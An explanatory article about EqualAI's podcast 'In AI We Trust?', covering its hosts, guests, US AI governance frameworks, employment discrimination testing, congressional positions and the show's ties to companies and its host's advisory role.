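# In AI We Trust?, the EqualAI podcast on responsible AI governance

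## What the podcast is and who makes it

*In AI We Trust?* is an interview podcast about how governments, companies and other institutions should build, use and control artificial intelligence. EqualAI, a US nonprofit, has published it since March 2021. Miriam Vogel, EqualAI's president and chief executive, hosts it, sometimes alone and sometimes with a co-host. Her guests have included members of Congress, federal regulators, company executives, researchers and journalists. Episode numbers in the show's public feed (Vogel, *In AI We Trust?*, 2021) reached 124 on 30 April 2026.

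The show relies on a few terms. *Responsible AI* means building and using AI so that it is lawful, fair, safe and accountable to the people it affects. *AI governance* means the rules, roles and checks that an organisation or state uses to control how people build and use AI. *Algorithmic bias* means that an automated system produces systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. For example, a program that sorts job applications is biased if it rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, whether or not anyone intended it.

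### EqualAI and Miriam Vogel

EqualAI's first purpose was to reduce unconscious bias in AI systems. Robert LoCascio, the founder of the chatbot company LivePerson, helped start the organization, along with Arianna Huffington and Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales.

EqualAI's purpose is now wider. On the podcast's website, it says it helps companies, policymakers and institutions put AI governance into practice. It also wants to spread AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI, judge its output and understand its limits, to "all Americans". The statement does not mention reducing bias, EqualAI's original purpose, though AI governance can include that goal.

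Vogel is a lawyer who graduated from Georgetown Law in 2001. Before EqualAI, she worked in the Obama administration, first at the White House, where she led a task force on equal pay, and then at the Justice Department. There she led the creation of training for federal law enforcement officers on implicit bias, which is prejudice that people act on without being aware of it. Her career fits the show's early interest in discrimination and civil rights law, and probably helps explain how a small podcast has interviewed so many people from Congress and the federal agencies. She later chaired the National AI Advisory Committee, according to her introduction on a health podcast run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but she no longer holds that post.

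The show is closely tied to Vogel personally. The feed lists her, not EqualAI, as its author and copyright holder, and she is the only host who has stayed from the first episode to the most recent ones.

### The launch at Georgetown Law

The Tech Institute at Georgetown Law hosted the launch on 10 March 2021. Vogel co-hosted with Mark Caine of the World Economic Forum. Their guests were Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York who had worked on AI ethics legislation, and Roger McNamee, a technology investor who had begun campaigning to regulate the largest technology companies. Georgetown Law's report, *Institute Tackles AI Ethics with U.S. Rep. Yvette Clarke & Roger McNamee* (2021), is the fullest written account of the discussion.

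Hillary Brill, the institute's interim executive director, opened by asking how to support innovation responsibly. Vogel then described a hopeful vision of AI that obeys the law and supports civil rights, democratic norms and consumer protection.

Clarke argued that algorithmic bias was urgent, even if it might not seem so during a pandemic and a national argument about police violence. She said it was "inherently linked" with both crises because algorithms had begun to take part in decisions that people used to make alone, such as who gets a job, who gets a mortgage and who goes to prison. She also made a commercial case: "Whoever cracks the code around diversity and inclusion is going to win."

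McNamee, speaking as an industry insider, said the industry was never meant to grow into today's "big tech" without first securing its essential responsibilities to society. He wanted a change of culture in Silicon Valley, backed by requirements that companies "must anticipate and mitigate harm", since the harm falls disproportionately on women and communities of color. Such requirements would go further than penalties for harm already done, because companies would have to look for problems before their products hurt anyone.

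The two agreed that companies should answer for what their systems do. Georgetown Law names no speaker from a company that builds AI, so the audience heard the case for regulation from a legislator and an activist, with no developer to explain what compliance would cost or which harms a company can realistically foresee. But by the end of 2021, Vogel had interviewed executives from IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, among others, on the podcast.

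### The co-hosts

Caine co-hosted through the first year. He left the Forum at the turn of 2022, and he and Vogel looked back on 2021 and said goodbye in the 7 January episode. Eleven days later, Vogel introduced Kay Firth-Butterfield as the new co-host. In *In AI we Trust welcomes its acclaimed new cohost, Kay Firth-Butterfield*, EqualAI said she had worked as an entrepreneur, barrister and judge, and was the Forum's head of artificial intelligence and machine learning. The first two co-hosts both came from the Forum, which was also EqualAI's partner in a course on responsible AI for executives.

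The show's general description included Firth-Butterfield's name for years, which can give the impression that she was the original co-host. It is less clear when she stopped co-hosting. She last appears as a host in the episode notes on 6 February 2023, for a conversation with two officials of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. From May of that year, Vogel brought in guest co-hosts, including Victoria Espinel, who heads the software trade group BSA, and Karyn Temple, general counsel of the Motion Picture Association and a member of EqualAI's board.

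The general description suggests that Firth-Butterfield's regular work on the show ended much later. In the spring of 2024 it still presented the show as Vogel's and Firth-Butterfield's, now giving Firth-Butterfield's affiliation as the Centre for Trustworthy Technology. The same wording was still on the show's page, EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*, above a February 2025 episode that Vogel hosted with someone else. The description was therefore out of date by then, and it is weak evidence for 2024 too. Firth-Butterfield's regular work on the show probably ended in the first months of 2023, but no farewell episode like Caine's fixes the date, and many notes from that period name no host.

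Rosalind Wiseman joined on 29 January 2025 for a series on AI literacy and co-hosted its first seven episodes, up to 23 April. Nuala O'Connor, a senior advisor to EqualAI, joined on 10 June, but she appears in the notes for only five of the sixteen episodes between then and the end of April 2026. Vogel hosted most of the others alone.

| Year | Numbered episodes | Co-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from March) | 36 | Mark Caine |
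| 2022 | 25 | Caine (first episode), then Kay Firth-Butterfield |
| 2023 | 22 | Firth-Butterfield until at least 6 February; guest co-hosts from May |
| 2024 | 15 | No regular co-host named |
| 2025 | 19 | Rosalind Wiseman (January to April), Nuala O'Connor (from June) |
| 2026 (to 30 April) | 6 | O'Connor on two episodes |

### Format and output

The pace has slowed a good deal. In its first nine months the show came out almost weekly. By 2024 it averaged one episode every three or four weeks, with gaps of two months on either side of July. Output recovered slightly in 2025, when the literacy series supplied most of the episodes. (The total for 2021 is sometimes given as 37. The feed skips from number 36 to number 38, and it also holds a short trailer from 2 March 2021, so the difference is a matter of what one counts.)

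For most of the show's run, each episode had one "big question", which was normally also the title, and usually one guest. In July 2023, Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, appeared in an episode titled "Is your AI system violating civil rights laws?" In another episode, a former White House adviser discussed whether AI can be as safe as seatbelts. Thirteen of the fifteen titles in 2024 contained a question, but only one of the twenty-five from January 2025 to April 2026 did. Newer titles tend to give the guest's name and position, or a theme.

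A typical episode lasts about 40 minutes. Since October 2021, the shortest has been a 16-minute conversation with the commentator Van Jones, which Vogel recorded live at an EqualAI summit in Washington. The longest has been a 76-minute interview with Judith Spitz, who runs a programme that brings more young people into technology careers. Returning guests include the AI researcher Andrew Ng, the former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff, and Athina Kanioura, PepsiCo's head of strategy.

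Besides interviewing outsiders, Vogel and her co-hosts have recorded reviews of the year and a report on Davos. In October 2025, Vogel and her co-authors, Paul Dongha and Ray Eitel-Porter, launched their book *Governing the Machine* in an episode, and that December she closed the year with an excerpt from it. In January 2026 she discussed EqualAI's new guide for company boards with two lawyers from WilmerHale, which had worked on it with EqualAI. The episodes on the book and the guide serve as publicity for EqualAI, and the host is unlikely to press hard on the weak points of either work.

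The show publishes a short description, called episode notes, with each recording. These notes are good evidence of who appeared, when, and on what subject, but much weaker evidence of what was argued. Some run to a paragraph with a reading list, while those for Clarke's return in October 2021 are a single sentence inviting people to find out why she makes AI a priority. The notes are also meant to attract listeners, so they contain plenty of praise for guests and rarely mention a disagreement.

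### How the show has described itself

The description at the head of the feed has changed several times. At the launch, Georgetown Law announced a podcast that would explore "the complex world of AI and ethics". After Firth-Butterfield joined, EqualAI's website presented the podcast as a survey of "the global landscape for inspiration and best practices", with a focus on responsible and trustworthy AI. Leaders from government, technology and civil society would help answer the big question.

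By spring 2024 the podcast's description had shifted slightly towards ideas. Vogel's Apple Podcasts listing for *In AI We Trust?* offered a big question "in ethical AI" and promised lawmakers, leading thinkers and well-known authors. A 2025 listing on the podcast-industry site Podnews returned to the earlier wording about best practices and named Vogel as the only host.

The current description departs further from all of these. In it, the podcast "amplifies leaders and voices" who define, develop and deploy best practices, and Vogel talks with guests to demystify the technology and discuss AI governance and AI literacy. The words "responsible", "trustworthy" and "ethical" are gone, along with the big question and the global survey. The podcast was once presented as an inquiry that could in principle reach an unwelcome answer, and is now presented as a platform for people already doing the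 work and a way to explain the subject to everyone else.

This is weak evidence, because the descriptions are a few sentences of marketing copy, and the case of Firth-Butterfield shows how long they can go without an update. None of the versions from 2022 onwards mentions bias, for instance, although Vogel devoted whole episodes to it in 2022.

### The audience

Very little is public about who listens. The 2025 Podnews listing gives an average score of 4.2 from 24 ratings on Apple Podcasts and Spotify, using data from the podcast research service Rephonic. EqualAI mentions the show's "global reach" in the notes to its literacy series but gives no number of downloads or countries.

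The podcast's 24 ratings don't show how many people listen to it. Most podcast listeners never leave a rating, and the share who do varies from show to show, so 24 ratings could come from a few hundred regular listeners or many thousands. With so few ratings, the average would have dropped from 4.2 to about 4.0 if one person had given one star instead of five. People who rate a show also aren't a random sample of its listeners, and the notes to one 2023 episode included a request for five-star ratings.

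Who listens to a policy podcast may matter more than how many people do. A few dozen congressional aides, agency lawyers and compliance officers could make a show useful to its publisher even if hardly anyone else had heard of it. But ratings don't show listeners' jobs, so they aren't evidence that this podcast has such an audience.

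## Lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies on the show

Federal officials usually came on the podcast to explain a document their agency had just published or was still writing. Between September 2021 and January 2025, Vogel interviewed the people behind two frameworks for managing AI, a White House statement of rights, guidance on hiring software and a new institute for testing AI models. She also interviewed at least five members of Congress. Officials had a good reason to appear, because most of the documents were voluntary and could only work if companies and agencies knew about them and chose to use them.

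### The GAO and NIST frameworks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In June 2021 it published a framework for judging how an organization uses AI. Two of the framework's authors, Taka Ariga and Stephen Sanford, discussed it on the show on 23 September. In the episode notes, Vogel called the framework one of the first US government resources on using and monitoring AI responsibly.

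The GAO's framework has four parts. Governance covers who is responsible for a system and what it is supposed to achieve. Data covers where the system's information comes from and whether it is reliable. Performance covers whether the results match the goals, and monitoring covers whether they still do after launch. Each part comes with questions for an auditor to ask and evidence to collect, so an agency can't pass just by publishing a list of principles. For a system that flags suspicious benefit claims, an auditor might request the test results, the name of the person who approved them, and the plan for responding if the error rate rises.

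In February 2024 the GAO checked one Homeland Security system against eleven of the framework's practices and found that the department had fully followed four. The GAO works for Congress, so its framework was less exposed to the change of president in January 2025 than documents from the White House and executive agencies.

Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) appeared five days after the GAO episode. NIST develops measurements and technical standards within the Commerce Department, and Congress had told it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST was still gathering opinions in September 2021, and the show notes included an invitation to its workshops and listening sessions. Tabassi returned with her colleague Reva Schwartz on 6 February 2023, eleven days after NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework.

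The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern*, *map*, *measure* and *manage*. Suppose a company wants to buy a program that ranks job applicants. To govern the program, the company decides who answers for it, who can switch it off and what rules staff must follow. To map the risks, it writes down what the program is for, whom it will affect and how it could go wrong, including for people the developer may have overlooked, such as applicants who use a screen reader. To measure the risks, it tests how often the program ranks good candidates low and whether this happens more often to women or older applicants. To manage the risks, it decides whether to use, fix, restrict or drop the program, and watches for problems afterwards. The company should repeat the process when the program or its use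 changes.

NIST breaks the four functions into 72 more specific outcomes and suggests ways to reach them in an online playbook. But it sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow the framework, find the same flaw in the same program, and make opposite decisions about using it. This flexibility lets almost any organization use the framework, but an applicant who hears that a company follows it learns something about the company's process and little about whether the program is fair.

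According to the notes, Vogel and Firth-Butterfield believed the framework would be "game changing". On the podcast of the Washington AI Network, a forum for AI policy discussion, Vogel later called it "one of the most applauded government documents" she had seen. The framework was popular, but it was also voluntary, which gave people few reasons to oppose it.

NIST added a companion guide for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Those cuts would leave the four functions in place. The framework has gained some legal weight in the states. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself by showing that it found a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's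 generative AI guide or a similar framework.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* while at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The White House published it in October 2022, and he discussed it on the show on 19 December.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights sets out five principles for protecting people affected by AI, whereas NIST wrote for organizations that build or use it. People should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, control over their data, notice that a system is in use with an explanation of its decisions, and a human they can turn to when it fails. Under these principles, an applicant rejected by a ranking program should be able to learn that a program was involved and ask a person to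 review the decision.

The episode's title asked whether AI can be as safe as seatbelts, and according to the notes Venkatasubramanian discussed how safety rules for new technologies have developed. Vogel made the same comparison in *Policy and Practice with Miriam Vogel*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI from about spring 2024. She said that people trust roads because of lane markings, seatbelts, airbags and speed limits, and that AI also needs some common standards, while other rules should vary by use. The comparison is a good argument for regulation, but the blueprint had much less force than seatbelt rules. Federal rules have required carmakers to fit seatbelts since 1968, whereas the blueprint created no new duties for companies and no new rights that a person could enforce in court.

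The blueprint is no longer policy. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and the blueprint disappeared from the White House website. Some of its ideas remain in the rules Trump's budget office issued for federal agencies in April 2025, which still require testing, human oversight and a way to appeal when agencies use AI for high-impact decisions.

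### Charlotte Burrows and the four-fifths test

Charlotte Burrows appeared on the show on 12 July 2023, when she was chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. Unlike the officials from NIST and the White House, she discussed laws that already bound employers. Keith Sonderling, another EEOC commissioner, gave the show two interviews.

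According to Vogel's notes, Burrows discussed how the agency applied two laws to AI: the Americans with Disabilities Act and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The notes list only her topics, but she explained her reasoning that October at the Brookings Institution, in *AI in Employment and Hiring* (2023).

Burrows described two main problems. Screening software can learn from the résumés of past employees, and if few of them were women, it may reject applicants who mention women's basketball or a women's college. Other software sets the pace of work and monitors whether people keep up. If it leaves no time for a prayer break, or for an extra bathroom break during pregnancy, the employer may be breaking the law. Burrows thought the second problem was easier to spot and often easier to fix, since an employer can start by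 making sure workers can reach a person who can make an exception.

Hiring software is harder to police because rejected applicants rarely know that a program was involved. Burrows said the EEOC was training its investigators to ask about clues, such as a rejection that arrived at 2 a.m., five minutes after the application. The agency had published its guidance on disability first because the public debate was mostly about race and gender. She worried that employers would assume the checks used for race and gender also worked for disability, where the law is different.

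Discrimination law covers both intentional discrimination and *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking requirement excludes one group much more than another without adequate justification. In its May 2023 guidance on Title VII, the EEOC explained how employers could check their software for disparate impact with the *four-fifths test*, a rule of thumb from 1978. The employer divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a result below 80% as a warning.

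The EEOC gave the example of a personality test scored by an algorithm. The test advances 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%).

30% ÷ 60% = 50%

This is well below 80%. To pass, the employer would have had to advance at least 20 of the 40 Black applicants.

Failing the test does not prove discrimination, partly because small samples can produce large gaps by chance. If each group had ten applicants, and six advanced from one and three from the other, the ratio would still be 50%. But a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if the software treated both groups alike. With the EEOC's 120 applicants, that probability is well under 1%. Software can also pass the test without being fair. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,400 of 10,000 women advanced, the software would pass with a ratio of 90%, even though chance would almost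 never produce such a gap.

Even when a gap is clearly real, the employer can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that excluded fewer people.

On Pondering AI, Vogel warned companies not to rely on their software suppliers: "The user is the one who will be found liable." She was right that buying software from someone else doesn't protect an employer, but suppliers may be liable too. In April 2024 the EEOC argued in court that federal discrimination law could cover Workday, which sells hiring software, and that July a judge let a case against Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent of employers.

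The EEOC has since retreated from this work. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Burrows, and the agency took its AI guidance off its website. In April he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the EEOC decided to close its pending ones by the end of September. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, so employers have reason to run the calculation the EEOC recommended under Burrows.

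### Members of Congress

The notes give few details of the lawmakers' positions, but the guests' bills and other public work help fill the gap.

Yvette Clarke, who had spoken at the show's launch, returned on 6 October 2021 for an episode on why AI needed regulation during a "racial reckoning". Of these guests, she sought the most extensive new duties for companies. Her Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in 2019, would make large companies assess automated systems for harms such as bias, under rules from the Federal Trade Commission.

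Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in AI, appeared on 26 April 2022. According to the notes, he was excited about uses such as treating long Covid and preventing suicide, but he also discussed possible harms and whether Congress could deal with them. In a later podcast interview, the AI-in-Gov Council's *From Congress to the Classroom*, he discussed the difficulty of passing federal AI law.

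Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, appeared on 27 September 2023 to discuss whether Congress could regulate AI. That June he had introduced a bill to create a commission that would recommend what to regulate and how. Clarke wanted Congress to impose duties on companies immediately, while Lieu wanted it to get expert advice before settling on broader rules. His approach lowers the risk of a badly written law, but it leaves people without new protection while the commission works. In January 2024 Lieu and Beyer joined two Republicans in proposing a much narrower measure that would require federal agencies to use the NIST framework.

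Judging by the notes, the interview with Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat and former Air Force officer, dealt least with legislation. On 3 May 2023 she talked about support for veterans, women and entrepreneurs, and how this related to her work on AI policy.

Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the only Republican of the five, appeared on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. The episode notes focus on innovation, health care and American leadership. On another occasion, he told the Washington AI Network that AI could help cure most cancers within five years. Rounds had helped run the Senate's AI Insight Forums, closed meetings with executives, researchers and advocates in 2023. He and three other senators then published a roadmap in which they called for much more research spending and left most lawmaking to the Senate's existing committees. His episode's title, about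 why every Senate committee was talking about AI, fits that approach.

The five differed more over what Congress should do first than over whether to regulate AI: make companies look for harm, take advice, or fund research and remove obstacles. By late 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills described here, nor any other general law regulating AI.

### Elizabeth Kelly and the AI Safety Institute

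Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that studied and tested advanced AI models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in November 2023 and that its concerns included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

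Kelly appeared on 31 October 2024. According to Vogel's notes, she covered the institute's guidance for companies, a new presidential memorandum on AI and national security, and agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the agreements, the companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Government testers could look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and tell the developer what they found. But the agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to stop a release.

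Trump won the presidential election five days after the episode came out. Kelly left in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department gave it a narrower focus on national security and the added task of resisting foreign rules the department considered burdensome to US companies. The center continued to test models and in September published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

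### Vogel as chair of the president's advisory committee

Vogel also advised the government for much of this period. On 14 April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2022) appointed 27 people to the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress had created to advise the president on AI, and made Vogel its chair. According to Nyczepir's (2022) *Commerce Appoints 27 Experts to National AI Advisory Committee*, members would serve three-year terms and included people from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services. The committee planned its first meeting for 4 May.

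The interviews with the GAO, with Tabassi alone and with Clarke came before this appointment, and the one with Beyer came out twelve days after it. In November 2022, Vogel interviewed Don Graves about US leadership in AI. As Deputy Commerce Secretary, he was the second most senior official in the department that had appointed her. Tabassi and Schwartz worked for NIST, which administered her committee. Kelly's institute was also part of NIST, though it is less certain that Vogel was still chair at the time of that interview. She held the post in spring 2024, and a full term would have lasted until April 2025. POLITICO's *The Business Case for Governing AI* described her as the former chair by the time she was promoting her book *Governing the Machine*.

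NAIAC could only advise, so Vogel had no authority over her guests, but she did have a stake in the work she interviewed them about. In February 2023 she promoted the NIST framework on her show, and in May her committee recommended that the government support its adoption. EqualAI taught companies about AI governance and stood to gain if more of them took the subject seriously. Vogel's praise may have been sincere, and her knowledge of the agencies probably improved her questions. But a more detached interviewer would have better served listeners who wanted to hear the framework's weaknesses.

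Vogel's role on NAIAC was public, and the notes to a November 2022 episode link to a recording of one of the committee's hearings. But the notes to the Graves, NIST and Kelly episodes don't mention her role. She may have mentioned it in the recordings.

Other members of the committee also took part in the show. Victoria Espinel, whose trade group, BSA, had an interest in AI legislation, co-hosted the Houlahan interview. Ylli Bajraktari, another original member, was a guest in May 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* lists Christopher Howard of Arizona State University among four later appointees, and he was a guest in March 2026.

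### Access and influence

The guest list is good evidence that Vogel had access to senior officials, but much weaker evidence that the podcast influenced them. Stronger evidence of influence would be an official crediting an episode with changing a decision, or a bill, agency document or committee report that draws on an episode. There is no publicly known example of either, or of a news report or scholarly study that traces a policy to the show.

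Vogel has a plausible claim to influence through NAIAC. She said on Pondering AI that the committee had recommended stronger AI leadership within federal agencies and the White House, and that both had followed. Biden's October 2023 order did require agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the Trump administration kept those posts. This is Vogel's own account, and many other people wanted the same thing. Even if she is right, the credit belongs to the committee, which had a legal duty to advise the president and could have made the same recommendation if its chair had not hosted a podcast.

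Press attention is also hard to credit to the podcast. Axios covered an article on AI and existing law by Vogel and Michael Chertoff a month before the two discussed it on the show.

Vogel's guests also made their arguments elsewhere. Burrows spoke at Brookings three months after her episode, and Kelly spoke at CSIS three months before hers. Even if a congressional aide had picked up one of their arguments, it would be hard to tell where the aide heard it.

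The show may have influenced its listeners more than its guests. An employer who heard Burrows, for example, might have checked its hiring software. Tabassi's first interview gave listeners the most direct way to shape policy, because NIST was still writing its framework and the show notes explained how to participate. Nobody has published a count of how many listeners took part.

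## Company executives and the case for governing AI inside firms

Most of the federal guidance discussed on the show was voluntary, so companies needed a reason other than legal obligation to follow it. The argument in the company episodes was that firms should govern their AI before the law compels them, because doing so limits their liability and earns trust. This is partly right, but the argument is much stronger for some companies than for others.

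### Liability and trust

Vogel was a guest on her own show in October 2024, when Victoria Espinel interviewed her and Michael Chertoff about their article, *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?* Companies waiting for Congress to pass an AI law may already be using AI in ways that violate existing law.

The drugstore chain Rite Aid, for example, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of failing to test the system's accuracy or train staff properly. Employees followed or confronted innocent customers, and basic testing might have prevented much of this harm. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The commission relied on its general power over unfair business practices.

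Vogel has also said that AI litigation rose sixfold in six years. The figure may come from Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, which counted 110 AI-related cases in US courts in 2022, roughly seven times as many as in 2016. If so, the number of cases was still small, and many were contract or intellectual property disputes that better testing would not have prevented. In surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of companies using AI also rose, from 20% in 2017 to 50% in 2022, so the risk to each company using it probably grew much less than sixfold. But the Stanford count ended before most of the copyright suits against generative AI companies were filed.

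Whether governance pays for itself depends on the company. If a review program costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 6% to 2%, it would break even on average.

(6% − 2%) × $5 million = $200,000

This company would just break even. A company with more to lose should spend more, and one that uses AI only to summarize meetings should spend less. The calculation also leaves out harm to people who never sue, such as job applicants who don't know that software rejected them, so a company can make a sensible financial decision and still do too little for them.

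Companies face pressure from the public as well as from lawsuits. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, chief scientist of Fiddler AI, said in September 2022 that members of the public were increasingly auditing companies' systems. Fiddler sells software for monitoring AI, so it would benefit if other companies worried about these audits.

The argument from trust is harder to test. Mira Lane, who led Microsoft's Ethics & Society group, described in April 2022 how she persuaded people to see responsible AI as added value instead of a tax. This can work inside a company, where engineers can see a review improve a product. But customers usually can't see the review, and a careless company can publish the same principles as a careful one. Without an independent check, customers have little reason to reward the careful company.

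### What the companies described

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles set goals, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons. Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for applying them, appeared on the show in March 2022.

A principle like "avoid unfair bias" is too general for an engineer to act on, so reviewers have to turn it into questions about a particular product: who will use it, whom it could harm, and which tests would reveal the harm. They can then ask for changes, restrict the product or advise against selling it. In December 2018, for example, Google said it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud service until it had worked through the policy questions.

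Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had announced that decision. According to EqualAI's *How do we make AI safety the new norm?* (2024), he came on the show in January 2024 and discussed "responsibility by design", the idea that a company should deal with possible harms while it builds a product. By the end of that month Google was splitting up Gennai's team, and she had left her post as its head. In February 2025 the company dropped its list of forbidden uses, which included weapons. Google may have had good reasons for both changes, but they show the main weakness of self-governance, which is that a company can withdraw its own rules whenever they become inconvenient.

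Amy Holcroft, chief privacy officer of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said in December 2021 that she was helping to set up the company's AI ethics advisory board and write its principles. A privacy office is a sensible place to start, because it already asks product teams what data they collect and why. The Spanish telecoms company Telefónica also had an ethics committee, and in June 2022 its representative Richard Benjamins explained how the company used the bottom line to reinforce its goals.

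PepsiCo's Athina Kanioura gave the view of a company that mainly sells food and drink. In April 2022 she discussed where PepsiCo used AI and, just as important according to Vogel's notes, where it did not. Not using AI is often the cheapest way for a company to control its risks. When Kanioura returned in February 2024, she talked about training employees, making people accountable for AI, and her wish list for AI and privacy regulation. The notes don't list her wishes, but an executive can reasonably want both internal governance and new laws, because common rules stop careless competitors from saving money by skipping tests.

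### Governing a chatbot, step by step

EqualAI and executives who had taken its course set out a more general method in a 2023 white paper, *An Insider's Guide to Designing and Operationalizing a Responsible AI Governance Framework*. Its six parts are values, accountability, documentation, defined processes, reviews by people with different roles, and continued monitoring.

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount for bereaved travelers afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$812.

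An airline following the white paper could govern such a chatbot like this:

1. It turns a general value, such as honesty, into a rule for this product: the chatbot must not promise a refund that the airline's policy doesn't allow.
2. It names one manager who answers for the chatbot and has the authority to switch it off.
3. The manager records what the chatbot is for, where it gets its information, and which questions it should pass to a person.
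4. The airline sets a test that the chatbot must pass before launch, such as answering 500 questions about refunds with no more than a fixed number of errors.
5. Lawyers, engineers and refund staff review the results. The refund staff matter most here, because they know which rules confuse customers.
6. After launch, employees check a sample of answers every week, and check again whenever a policy changes. If there are too many errors, the manager restricts the chatbot or turns it off.

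The fourth and sixth steps are the most important because they give the airline a numerical threshold for stopping the product. Without one, a company could hold every meeting and complete every form and still launch a chatbot that gives bad advice.

The case also shows a limit of the argument from liability, because checking answers every week would cost far more than C$812. The checks make financial sense only if many customers might file claims, or if bad publicity would cost the airline much more than the refund.

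### Boards of directors and *Governing the Machine*

In the notes to Vogel's January 2026 interview with WilmerHale's Jessica Lewis and Joshua Geltzer about the *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, EqualAI described board involvement as "no longer optional" and, increasingly, a legal requirement. Vogel had been making a similar case since at least January 2022, when she and Robert Eccles published an article on why boards should oversee AI.

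US law gives this claim some support. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a deadly listeria outbreak. According to the lawsuit, the board had no system for overseeing food safety.

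By analogy, the board of a company that sells AI for medical diagnosis should probably get regular reports on the software's errors. It's much less clear that the law requires a furniture maker's board to discuss the company's chatbot. The duty only requires an honest effort, and shareholders rarely win these cases. WilmerHale also advises companies on such questions, so it stands to gain when directors worry about them.

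Vogel's book *Governing the Machine* makes the case at greater length. Her co-authors know the subject from inside large companies. According to EqualAI's *Governing the Machine Book Launch* (2025), Dongha is head of responsible AI and AI strategy at the bank NatWest, and Eitel-Porter is an Accenture Luminary. According to its subtitle, the book aims to help readers navigate AI's risks and "unlock its true potential". Guests on the show likewise tend to present governance as a way to use more AI safely, and seldom as a reason to use less.

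### The Badge Program

EqualAI's Badge Program is a course for executives in which participants hear from outside experts and get guidance from EqualAI's advisers. One of the experts was Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms for a living and wrote a well-known book on harmful ones. Holcroft told Vogel that she had put O'Neil's session to use immediately.

Two episodes in October 2023 were largely about the program and the white paper. In the first, Vogel interviewed three alumni: Xuning Tang of Verizon, Diya Wynn of Amazon Web Services and Catherine Goetz of LivePerson. In the second, EqualAI advisers Victoria Espinel and Reggie Townsend described guiding the participants, and Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind joined them to discuss the paper.

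Listeners could learn from these episodes how people in different companies approach the same job. But all six guests had helped to write the paper, taken the course or helped to run it, so none was well placed to judge whether the paper or the course worked. A badge shows that an executive has completed some training, but it provides little evidence that the executive's employer builds fair or safe systems.

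### Independence and funding

Many company guests had a connection to EqualAI, and the episode notes usually mentioned it.

| Person | Appearance | Connection to EqualAI | In that episode's notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heather Cox, Humana | June 2021 | Company signed EqualAI's pledge to reduce bias | Yes |
| Amy Holcroft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise | December 2021 | Badge Program | Yes |
| Meghna Sinha, Verizon | January 2022 | Badge Program | Yes |
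| Marco Casalaina, Salesforce | February 2022 | Recommended the Badge Program | Yes |
| Joe Bradley, LivePerson | August 2022 | Badge Program; employer's founder helped start EqualAI | Badge Program only |
| Tang, Wynn and Goetz | October 2023 | Badge Program; Goetz also worked for LivePerson | Badge Program only |
| Reggie Townsend, SAS | October 2023 | Adviser | Yes |
| Victoria Espinel, BSA | May and October 2023, October 2024 | Adviser | October 2023 only |
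| Karyn Temple, Motion Picture Association | November 2023 (co-host) | Board member | Yes |
| Lewis and Geltzer, WilmerHale | January 2026 | Partners on the boards playbook | Yes |

The most important omission from the notes is that Bradley's boss had helped to create EqualAI. Bradley was LivePerson's chief scientist when he appeared, and Robert LoCascio, its founder, still ran the company. Bradley's EqualAI course is in the notes, and Vogel may have mentioned LoCascio's role in the recording. Espinel's case is less clear, because she may not have been an adviser on all three dates.

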